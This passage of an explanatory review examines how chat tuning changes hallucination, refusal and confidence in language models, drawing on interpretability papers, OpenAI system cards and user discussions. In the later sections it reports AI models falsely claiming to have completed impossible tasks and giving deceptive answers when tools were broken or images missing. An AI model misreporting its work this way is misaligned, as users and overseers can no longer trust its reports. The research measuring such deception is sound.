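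They then used these features to steer the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained partly on examples of declining to answer. When they added the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom the model declined to discuss without the added feature. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

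Steering required a change about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, so these results may not reflect what happens in ordinary use. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second test in which they edited the chat model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name direction. The model then declined far fewer questions, which is better evidence that it normally relies on a signal that was there before tuning.

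The signal may reflect only how familiar a name looks, rather than what the model has learned about it. Models tend to learn more facts about common names, so familiarity alone would separate the two groups almost as well.

The chat models also didn't fully use the information they had. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, its output still favored "yes". In the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, one feature partly predicted which of the questions the model attempted it would get wrong, before it answered (AUROC 0.73). Ferrando and colleagues found this feature in the chat model, so it may or may not have existed before tuning.

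### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the researchers left out the chat template and gave the model an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, it answered pickleball, although the name was unknown. When they asked about his sport in a chat, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. The same model can therefore invent an answer in one format and decline in another, although the two prompts were also worded differently.

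"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model declines to answer by default in a chat. Features that are active in any chat prompt turn on a group of "can't answer" features, and unfamiliar names make this group more active. A familiar name like Michael Jordan turns on "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport he plays.

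Most of the steering results fit this account. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the features down for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

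The same mechanism may explain some fabrications. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write, but it declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, and when the researchers reduced the activation of these features far enough, the model declined to answer. A familiar name can apparently suppress a refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact.

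If so, tests that use invented names may misrepresent a chat model's reliability. The unfamiliar name of an invented medicine prompts the model to decline, but an obscure question about a famous person contains no such cue.

Lindsey and colleagues studied one model and did not trace its base version. They also chose to present cases where their method worked, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

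### What the base and tuned versions share

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where the models stored facts, they ran each one on a true statement (e.g. Paris is in France) and a false one (e.g. Seattle is in France). They then copied the activity for one token at one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's output for the false statement moved toward "true".

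The important locations were nearly the same before and after tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two versions was at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Copying activity from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but copying it the other way often didn't. Tuning kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

The researchers also computed a truth direction, the average activity for true statements minus the average for false ones. On statements about cities, a classifier built from the base model's direction was about 96% accurate on the tuned model, compared with 95% for one built from the tuned model's own direction. The researchers supplied these simple statements, so the result doesn't show that either model can recognize what it has made up in a free-form answer.

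The result was very different for refusals of harmful requests. The table shows how often the fully tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests when the researchers removed a refusal direction, and how often it refused harmless requests when they added one.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
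| Fully tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had little effect on the fully tuned model. It had more effect on the version with only supervised fine-tuning, which refused 85% of harmless requests when the researchers added the direction.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who found that features from a base model controlled refusals in a chat model. But those features respond to something in the question, while a refusal direction may have more to do with producing the reply. A base model could already detect unfamiliar names, and tuning could then connect that signal to a newly learned way of declining. Lindsey and colleagues propose a similar process for harmful requests, in which a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining and tuning connects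 them to general features that trigger a refusal.

Du and colleagues had less success explaining why tuning changes a model's confidence. They examined entropy neurons because these affect the model's probabilities much as temperature does, and adjusting the temperature can repair some of the damage to calibration. But the base and tuned versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so something else must cause the change.

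### Do hallucinations have their own neurons?

A stronger claim is that the same few neurons are involved in hallucinations before and after tuning. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones using less than 0.1% of a model's neurons. Across six tuned models, the classifiers correctly judged 70% to 84% of new answers to TriviaQA questions, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used random neurons.

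The classifiers also did better than chance on the corresponding base models, and tuning had generally changed the selected neurons less than others. Amplifying these neurons in the tuned models generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to mistaken corrections and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that this tendency forms in pretraining and remains after tuning.

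The evidence for a general hallucination mechanism is weaker. The classifiers learned from questions that a model always got right and questions that it always got wrong, so the neurons may partly track how obscure a question is. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right on only 43% of questions about nonexistent things, while guessing would get about 50%. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models on six subjects, including law, finance and science. A classifier's average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject it was trained on but only 0.56 on a different subject.

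Even if tuning leaves these neurons unchanged, the tuned model won't necessarily hallucinate as often as the base model. Tuning could change when the neurons become active, or teach the model to decline to answer when they do.

### New and amplified features

Chat tuning can add features that the base model lacks. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, which learns a single set of features for both models. They found features specific to the chat version, including one for false information and several for different triggers of refusal.

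They also showed that an earlier kind of crosscoder had labeled many features as exclusive to the chat model when the base model had them too. Its training penalty could reduce a feature's measured contribution to the base model to zero even if the feature was only weaker there. The chat-specific features come from a corrected method, so they are reasonable evidence that tuning does more than connect existing signals.

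Tuning can also make existing components stronger. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on questions where the prompt suggested a wrong answer. The components that retrieve answers barely changed, but the ten strongest early components that carry a stated opinion had more than twice as much effect after tuning. A tuned model might therefore repeat a user's false claim more readily while still storing the right answer.

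### Refusals for different reasons

The signals for different kinds of refusal also overlap. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied two tuned models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They used pairs of questions that differed in only one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged the difference in the model's activity over 64 pairs to get an abstention direction for missing knowledge. They found directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests in the same way.

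Adding a direction in Qwen3-4B's middle layers made the model decline more of the ambiguous questions and those about invented things, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer. Random directions had no clear effect. In one example, the model confidently gave a wrong date for a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. After the researchers added the direction for ambiguous questions, it asked which bill the user meant.

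However, steering also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered, and at the strongest setting more than 10% of its responses broke down, for example into repetition. Changing one kind of refusal could also affect another. When asked who played a nonexistent film character, Qwen3-4B initially gave an uncertain answer. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named a nonexistent actress.

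This suggests that safety training could lower a model's measured hallucination rate by making it more cautious in general. The tuned version of Dream 7B, which often declined to discuss medicines, may be an example. But Itai and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether tuning created the overlap. They also measured only whether the model declined, so the steered models may have withheld right answers as well as wrong ones.

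### How much of the gap could this explain?

If tuning mainly teaches a model to decline when a name is unfamiliar, the reduction in wrong answers depends heavily on the questions asked. Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 questions wrongly, 40 about unfamiliar names and 20 about familiar ones. A tuned version that declined every question about an unfamiliar name, and was otherwise unchanged, would give 20 wrong answers. If instead 20 of the base model's errors were about unfamiliar names and 40 about familiar ones, the tuned version would give 40.

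These studies don't provide the figures needed to do this calculation for a real benchmark. Ferrando and colleagues came closest when they removed the unknown-name feature from a chat model. But they counted refusals, not how many of the answers that replaced them were right or wrong, and they didn't compare the result with the base model's error rate. Most of the models studied had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the mechanisms may differ in the much larger chat models people use today.

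Most of the evidence on missing knowledge comes from short questions about named people, places and works. When a model adds an unsupported detail to a summary, there may be no unfamiliar name to prompt it to decline. The known-entity features therefore don't obviously explain why InstructGPT makes up details less often in closed-domain tasks.

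## What do developers compare when they report fewer hallucinations?

When OpenAI has reported fewer hallucinations in its recent releases, it has compared the new model with an earlier chat model. None of the comparisons below includes a base model, so they don't isolate the effect of chat tuning.

The table lists the main results from four OpenAI releases. Two are system cards, in which a developer describes its safety tests, and two are product announcements. The system cards are the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the announcements are *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). "Flagged" conversations are ones that ChatGPT users had reported for factual errors.

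| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Unit | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o1 | PersonQA | Answers | Not stated | Rate up from 16% to 33% |
| o4-mini | o1 | PersonQA | Answers | Not stated | Rate up from 16% to 48% |
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Claims | On | Rate 26% lower |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Claims | On | Rate 65% lower |
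| GPT-5.3 Instant | "Prior models" | Medicine, law, finance and similar | Not stated | On; off | Rate 26.8% lower; 19.7% lower |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | "Prior models" | Flagged conversations | Not stated | On; off | 22.5% lower; 9.6% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law, finance and similar | Claims | Not stated | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged conversations | Claims | Not stated | 37.3% fewer |

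OpenAI describes the grader only for GPT-5.

### Why o3 did worse than o1

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test made up of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. Outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details about it.

All three models in the comparison are reasoning models, which OpenAI trains with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. More surprisingly, o3 was more accurate than o1 (59% versus 47%) but had twice its hallucination rate. OpenAI attributes this partly to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong.

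The numbers fit this explanation. If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA results for GPT-5, then o1 left 37% of questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. For every hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. A user who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right answer is good would have been better off with o1.

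A newer chat model can hallucinate more than an older one, as o3 did compared with o1. We can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused the increase, because the two models may differ in other ways. OpenAI said that the cause needed more research.

The older model's score can also change between documents. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 51% of SimpleQA questions, but the GPT-5 system card that August put o3's rate at 46%. OpenAI says it tests the latest versions of released models, so the values may differ from those at launch. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 40%, which is 6 points lower than o3's August rate but 11 points lower than its April rate.

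### One set of results, several percentages

For GPT-5, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and looked for errors. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons first, with o3. The rates behind the headline percentages appear in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

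| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.9% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 4.5% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 20.6% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per answer | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The error rate per claim was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and the share of answers with a major error was 44% lower. Part of the 44% drop may come from shorter answers, since gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims. If every claim was either correct or incorrect, the number of incorrect claims per answer fell 38%, from about 1.0 to 0.6. OpenAI could have accurately advertised a reduction of 26%, 38% or 44%, depending on the measure it chose.

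Answer length explains much less of the difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. The newer model made only 6% fewer correct claims per answer, while the number of incorrect claims fell from about 1.1 to 0.3.

These rates depend on a grader whose reliability is hard to judge. When people independently assessed the claims the grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. But if about 10% of the claims were false, a grader that marked every claim as correct would have been right about 90% of the time. We can't conclude much from the 75% without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims for this check.

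OpenAI also tested its reasoning models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, which require long factual answers. This time o3 graded the answers by listing the relevant claims in each one, checking them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marking each claim true, false or unsure. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 whether or not the tested models could browse, so better search wasn't the only cause.

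Using o3 to grade its own answers could have biased the results, but probably not in GPT-5's favor. If o3 tends to miss its own errors, the test would have undercounted them.

### Percentages without rates

For the two Instant models, OpenAI published only relative reductions. A drop of 52.5% could mean that the share of false claims fell from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. In medicine, a 9.5% rate would still be a serious problem for users.

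It's also unclear whether the 52.5% is a drop in the number of false claims or in the share of claims that are false. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 Instant "produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" and that its answers are tighter and more to the point. A model that made half as many claims, with the same share of them false, would produce 50% fewer hallucinated claims. OpenAI says the shorter answers lose no substance, but it doesn't give the number of correct claims per answer, which it did give for GPT-5.

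An example in the announcement shows another difficulty with counting claims. A user asks whether some incorrect algebra looks right. Both models first say that it does, then notice that the solution fails. GPT-5.5 Instant goes on to find the mistake and solve the equation, while GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution. The newer model's answer is clearly better, but a grader still has to decide whether its opening statement counts as a hallucination when the same answer later corrects it.

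The tests on flagged conversations use prompts that an earlier model got wrong, which puts that model at a disadvantage. If the flagged answers came from GPT-5.3 Instant, some of the 37.3% reduction could be due to selection. If they came from a model older than both models being compared, the selection might favor neither. OpenAI doesn't say which model wrote them. This selection problem doesn't obviously affect the high-stakes prompts, so the 52.5% figure may be more reliable, despite its other ambiguities.

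### How could GPT-5.5 improve and still have a rate of 86%?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about two weeks before GPT-5.5 Instant. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of difficult questions without web search, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder, in *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, judged the model more of a step backward than forward at declining questions it can't answer.

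A user made the same complaint in *GPT-5.5*, a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News. A commenter writing as an OpenAI employee defended the model, saying that results had improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to 5.4 to 5.5 on an internal test of ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations. Two people in the discussion say they work at OpenAI, but nothing confirms that either of them wrote this defense. The claim is plausible because the test closely resembles the flagged conversations OpenAI had described in March, but it is unverified, since anyone could have read that description and the commenter gave no figures.

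Even if the claim is true, it doesn't conflict with the outside test, because a model can improve on its predecessors and still do worse than a competitor. The commenter compared GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's earlier models, while the Hacker News complaint compared it with Claude.

The 86% is also a percentage of only the questions that GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly. The model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Such a rate can rise from one model to the next without more wrong answers, if the newer model correctly answers questions that the older one declined.

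The commenter also pointed out that ChatGPT can search the web, which AA-Omniscience doesn't allow, and that a model will score better on the test if it responds with a clarifying question, even if it would have made something up once the user had replied. The commenter's claim that the test gives no credit for hedging is only partly true, since the grader treats some hedged guesses as abstentions.

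The criticism that GPT-5.5 guesses too often still stands. The article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a hallucination rate of about 50% on the same test. Gemini had the highest main score, 33 points, which implies that it got about 55% of the questions right and 22% wrong. So GPT-5.5 gave about 2 more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini, and about 15 more wrong ones.

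GPT-5.5 also made another kind of false statement more often than its predecessor. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave it an impossible programming task. According to the same article, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A test of factual errors in ordinary conversations wouldn't detect this change.

### What changes in a new release?

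Developers change many things between one chat model and the next. Apart from any changes to the base model, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to browse more effectively and make fewer errors when answering from memory. It also changed how the model handles unsafe requests and added a router that sends each question to either the fast model or the reasoning model. With GPT-5.3 Instant, it reduced refusals and caveats and improved the use of search results. GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search and draws more on the user's past chats. Any of these changes could alter the number of false statements in an answer.

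The published results hint at which changes mattered. In flagged conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant's reduction in hallucinations was more than twice as large with web search as without it, so some of the gain probably came from better use of search. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's results, since o3, which reasons before answering, had almost the same error rate per claim as GPT-4o, which doesn't.

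The clearest evidence for an effect of tuning comes from OpenAI's deception tests. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken or part of the request was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. It then tested the model in similar situations:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
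| Questions about images that were missing: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Questions that can't be answered properly: share recognized | 44% | 53% |

The first two results are large improvements on the kinds of task the training covered. The gain on AbstentionBench, a public test of unanswerable and poorly specified questions, was much smaller. This suggests that the training worked but didn't fully carry over to other kinds of question. However, because the comparison is with o3, OpenAI would need to test a version of gpt-5-thinking without this training to show how much of the difference the training caused.

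Outsiders often don't know whether a new release has a new base model. When GPT-5.5 came out, one Hacker News user asked whether it was a larger, newly pretrained model or only another round of tuning. A comparison with the previous model would show the effect of changes made after pretraining if the two shared a base model, but would otherwise combine that effect with the effect of the new base model.

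### How a developer could separate the effects

A developer could separate the effect of a new base model from that of new tuning by testing all four combinations. The error rates in this table are invented:

| | Old tuning | New tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20% | 14% |
| New base model | 16% | 9% |

Users see only the 11-point drop from the old chat model to the new one. The full table shows that the new tuning removes 6 points on the old base model and 7 on the new one. The new base model accounts for the other 4 or 5.

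This design compares one tuning recipe with another. To find out whether chat tuning reduces hallucination, the developer would also need to test each base model, using a prompt with worked examples. The developer would have to turn search off for every model, because a base model may not be able to use it. Testing versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning would show which step changed the hallucination rate. The developer could then turn search on for the tuned models and vary the amount of reasoning, to measure those effects separately.

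The developer would need to publish the shares of questions that each version answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, along with the numbers of correct and incorrect claims in its long answers. It would also need to explain how it chose the prompts and describe the grader.

Testing all four combinations of old and new base models with old and new tuning recipes would require extra training, since developers don't normally apply an old recipe to a new base model. Developers can test the untuned base model without extra training because they already have it. In 2023, OpenAI published TruthfulQA scores for both the base and tuned versions of GPT-4.

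## Is chat more than a change of user interface?

Chat tuning is more than a change of interface. In a 2026 test of six open models, tuning raised accuracy and made the models much more overconfident, even when researchers left out the chat format. ChatGPT's developers described it as largely the same technology in a more convenient form, but they were mostly comparing it with models OpenAI had already tuned.

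People who discuss this question often treat three claims as one: that a message box on a free website made an existing model easier to use, that training on dialogues improved the model's answers, and that tuning changed what the model will assert, for example by making it reply "I don't know" more often. All three could be true of the same product. But a message box can't change a model's answer to a given prompt, so it can't explain a lower error rate on a fixed set of questions.

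### What ChatGPT's developers said

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history published a few months after ChatGPT's release, draws on interviews with four people at OpenAI who had worked on it. John Schulman said that the models' raw capabilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially", but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that programmers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called ChatGPT and the models OpenAI offered to programmers "fundamentally the same technology", with RLHF as perhaps a small difference.

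Schulman was comparing ChatGPT with OpenAI's other recent models, some of which were tuned. Liam Fedus, another of the developers, said that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, using similar methods. (The InstructGPT in the 2022 paper was a version of GPT-3, so he presumably meant a later model in the series.) Similar benchmark scores for ChatGPT and InstructGPT would be little evidence of how either compares with a base model. RLHF, which Murati set aside as a "small difference", is a large part of what separates a chat-tuned model from its base model.

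The same interviews also contain evidence that OpenAI changed more than the interface. Fedus said the team had added conversational data, which had "a big positive impact". According to Leike, the people rating answers looked for some behavior specific to an assistant, such as asking a follow-up question when a request is unclear and not claiming abilities it doesn't have. This kind of training directly changes what a model asserts, at least about itself.

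Schulman also said that factuality had been the team's biggest concern before the release. OpenAI's "limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual than other models, so the company went ahead. This is the oral history's most relevant remark about hallucination, but Schulman gave no figures, and the only other model he named was InstructGPT.

A chat model could give far fewer false answers than its base model and still get a similar benchmark score, because a benchmark that counts only correct answers scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Such a drop would also fit OpenAI's 2022 statement that tuning "unlocks" abilities already present in GPT-3. If a base model can decline to answer under some prompts, tuning that makes it decline by default unlocks an existing ability and reduces its error rate.

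### Would training on good dialogues have been enough?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano defended the RLHF work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some people concerned about AI safety thought the research had done harm by making AI more profitable and speeding up its development. Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, because imitation learning, which trains a model on example answers, worked nearly as well.

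The main critic in the comments, probably Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. He thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it caused most of the success.

Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and had made it easy for the public to try. Most people also hadn't noticed how good language models already were, so ChatGPT surprised them. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

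His critic disagreed, arguing that good example dialogues are hard to produce and that RLHF gives developers finer control. He thought that without this control, it would have been much harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Someone replied that the earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were much weaker.

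Neither side had a clean comparison. Christiano cited two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and judged the difference between them modest. Another commenter explained that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. So both had learned from human ratings, and text-davinci-003 may have differed in other ways.

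A later comment cited Sydney, the model behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that RLHF is important. It said that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts instead of RLHF, which was a guess, and that the result behaved too badly to be a viable product. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not.

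One commenter came closer to the view that only the interface mattered, attributing most of the excitement to a convenient, free chat window. But they were comparing RLHF with a makeshift combination of imitation and prompting, not with a plain base model. Another commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. This was one person's experience, and they admitted that poor prompting could explain it.

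The exchange was about commercial success, and nobody in it compared how often the models made false statements. Two training recipes could produce equally popular chatbots with quite different hallucination rates. OpenAI had already found large differences in hallucination rates between models trained with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning in its own InstructGPT experiments.

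### Why usage figures can't decide the matter

The number of people using ChatGPT two months after its launch is uncertain. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million, while Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* gives more than 30 million, based on two people with knowledge of the figures.

An exact count of users wouldn't help much, because it would reflect the combined effect of many differences between ChatGPT and the original GPT-3. ChatGPT had a newer underlying model, new training data, RLHF, a chat window and a great deal of publicity, and it was free. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI itself didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

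Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot months before ChatGPT and, according to Khaleej Times, it flopped, so a chat window isn't enough to make a language model popular. But BlenderBot ran on a different model with different training, so its failure doesn't show which of ChatGPT's other features made ChatGPT popular.

Popularity is also a poor measure of accuracy. People stop using a chatbot over false answers only if they notice the errors and care about them. A convincing chatbot could therefore keep more users than one that makes fewer errors but declines more questions.

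### Overconfidence with and without the chat format

Testing the same tuned model with and without its chat template is a better way to separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that option. They also tested the base models, using plain text. The table gives averages across the six pairs of models, calculated from the published results.

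| Model and format | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

The models couldn't decline to answer, so higher accuracy meant fewer wrong answers. Tuning reduced wrong answers by about four per hundred questions, and the chat template reduced them by about one more. Some of the gain from tuning may come from the prompt, which contained no worked examples and could have put the base models at a disadvantage.

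Tuning caused most of the loss of calibration, which appeared even when the tuned models received the same plain text as the base models. Without the chat template, Qwen3 4B's calibration error was 4 points before tuning and 24 points after. An earlier comparison found Qwen3's tuned versions better calibrated than its base versions, so the size and even the direction of the effect may depend on how researchers prompt the models and measure their confidence.

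Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each option as a percentage. The average calibration error was 39 points for the base models, 55 for the tuned models in plain text and 61 for the tuned models with the chat template. So tuning made stated confidence less well calibrated too. Earlier tests couldn't have shown this because they included only chat models.

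However, the chat template reduced the calibration error for three of the six models when the researchers asked each model whether an option was correct and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

### Does a model trust its own answers more?

The role labels in a chat template can affect how confident a model is in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four answer options either as the assistant's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the tuned model how likely the answer was to be correct.

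The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage and 27 when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. So did the open models on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options.

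The researchers call this an ownership bias. They suggest that when an answer is labeled as the model's own, the model treats it as one it must have had reason to give. But in the multiple-choice test, the researchers inserted all four answers, so the model hadn't necessarily chosen any of them. The percentage question also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so some of the effect may come from the word "your" rather than the label on the message.

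Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence rating. This reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method. But anything that lowered the model's confidence in every option would have produced some of this improvement. Only one of the four options is right, so a model's average confidence across them should be 25%. Average confidence was between 50% and 79% for answers labeled as the assistant's, and between 34% and 61% for those labeled as the user's.

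For spotting hallucinations, it matters more whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers generally saw no clear separation in either condition. A user who pastes an answer into a new conversation may therefore get a lower confidence rating without learning much about whether the answer is false.

### Follow-up questions and corrections

Conversation could reduce false answers in ways that single-question tests wouldn't detect. Murati told a16z that OpenAI had moved from WebGPT to ChatGPT partly because dialogue lets people ask questions, correct each other and express uncertainty. If someone asks when "the bill" passed, a chat model can ask which bill they mean. A base model, which only continues the text, is more likely to give a date or write something unrelated.

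Corrections help less, because the user has to suspect an error. Somebody who asks for a stranger's birthday usually can't tell if the date is wrong. Users can also challenge right answers, and tuned models sometimes change them. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the user challenges 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If the model changes half of each group, and every wrong answer it changes becomes correct, it fixes five errors and introduces five new ones, so 30 answers are still wrong after 20 extra exchanges.

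The ownership effect could coexist with this tendency to give in, even though simple deference would have made models more confident in the answers labeled as the user's. In the ownership comparison, the user supplies an answer and asks for a rating, whereas models give in when the user objects to what they have already said. A model could overrate its earlier answer when asked neutrally and still abandon it under pressure.

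Long conversations also make models less reliable. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of generation task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models received either complete instructions in a single message or incomplete instructions at the start of a conversation that ran over several turns. Their performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn conversations.

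Laban splits this loss into two parts. Aptitude is how well a model does in its best runs of a task, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. In an invented example, a model scores between 75 and 90 with complete instructions and between 35 and 85 over several turns. Its aptitude falls by 5 points, while its unreliability rises from 15 to 50. The real results also showed a minor loss of aptitude and a much larger rise in unreliability. Once a model went wrong in a conversation, it tended not to recover.

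These scores measure success at the tasks, not hallucination, since a program can fail without containing a false claim about the world. Still, if a model makes up a detail early in a conversation and then relies on it, that error can lead to several more. Overconfidence in its earlier messages could contribute to this, but neither study tested the connection.

The result suggests that users will do better to put all their requirements into one message than to add them one at a time. It also complicates the case that chat improves accuracy, because the back-and-forth that lets a user clarify a question also gives the model more chances to go wrong.

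### Do readers believe a chatbot more easily?

The chat interface can affect readers even if it leaves the model's answers unchanged. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 1,222 participants. People rated the credibility of short texts on general knowledge, half of which contained factual errors or contradictions. They saw the same content as a static encyclopedia page, watched a chatbot type it out, or heard it from a voice assistant.

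In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones when they heard them from the voice assistant than when they read them on the static page. For the text chatbot, the difference from the static page was significant only in the second experiment. Brand names such as ChatGPT and Wikipedia made no significant difference. So the evidence that conversation makes errors harder to notice is stronger for speech than for text chat. Participants only watched or listened, so the results don't show what happens when people ask their own questions and can challenge the answers.

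*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) used a similar design with health claims. Its 405 participants, many of them students, read two true and two false texts as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication.

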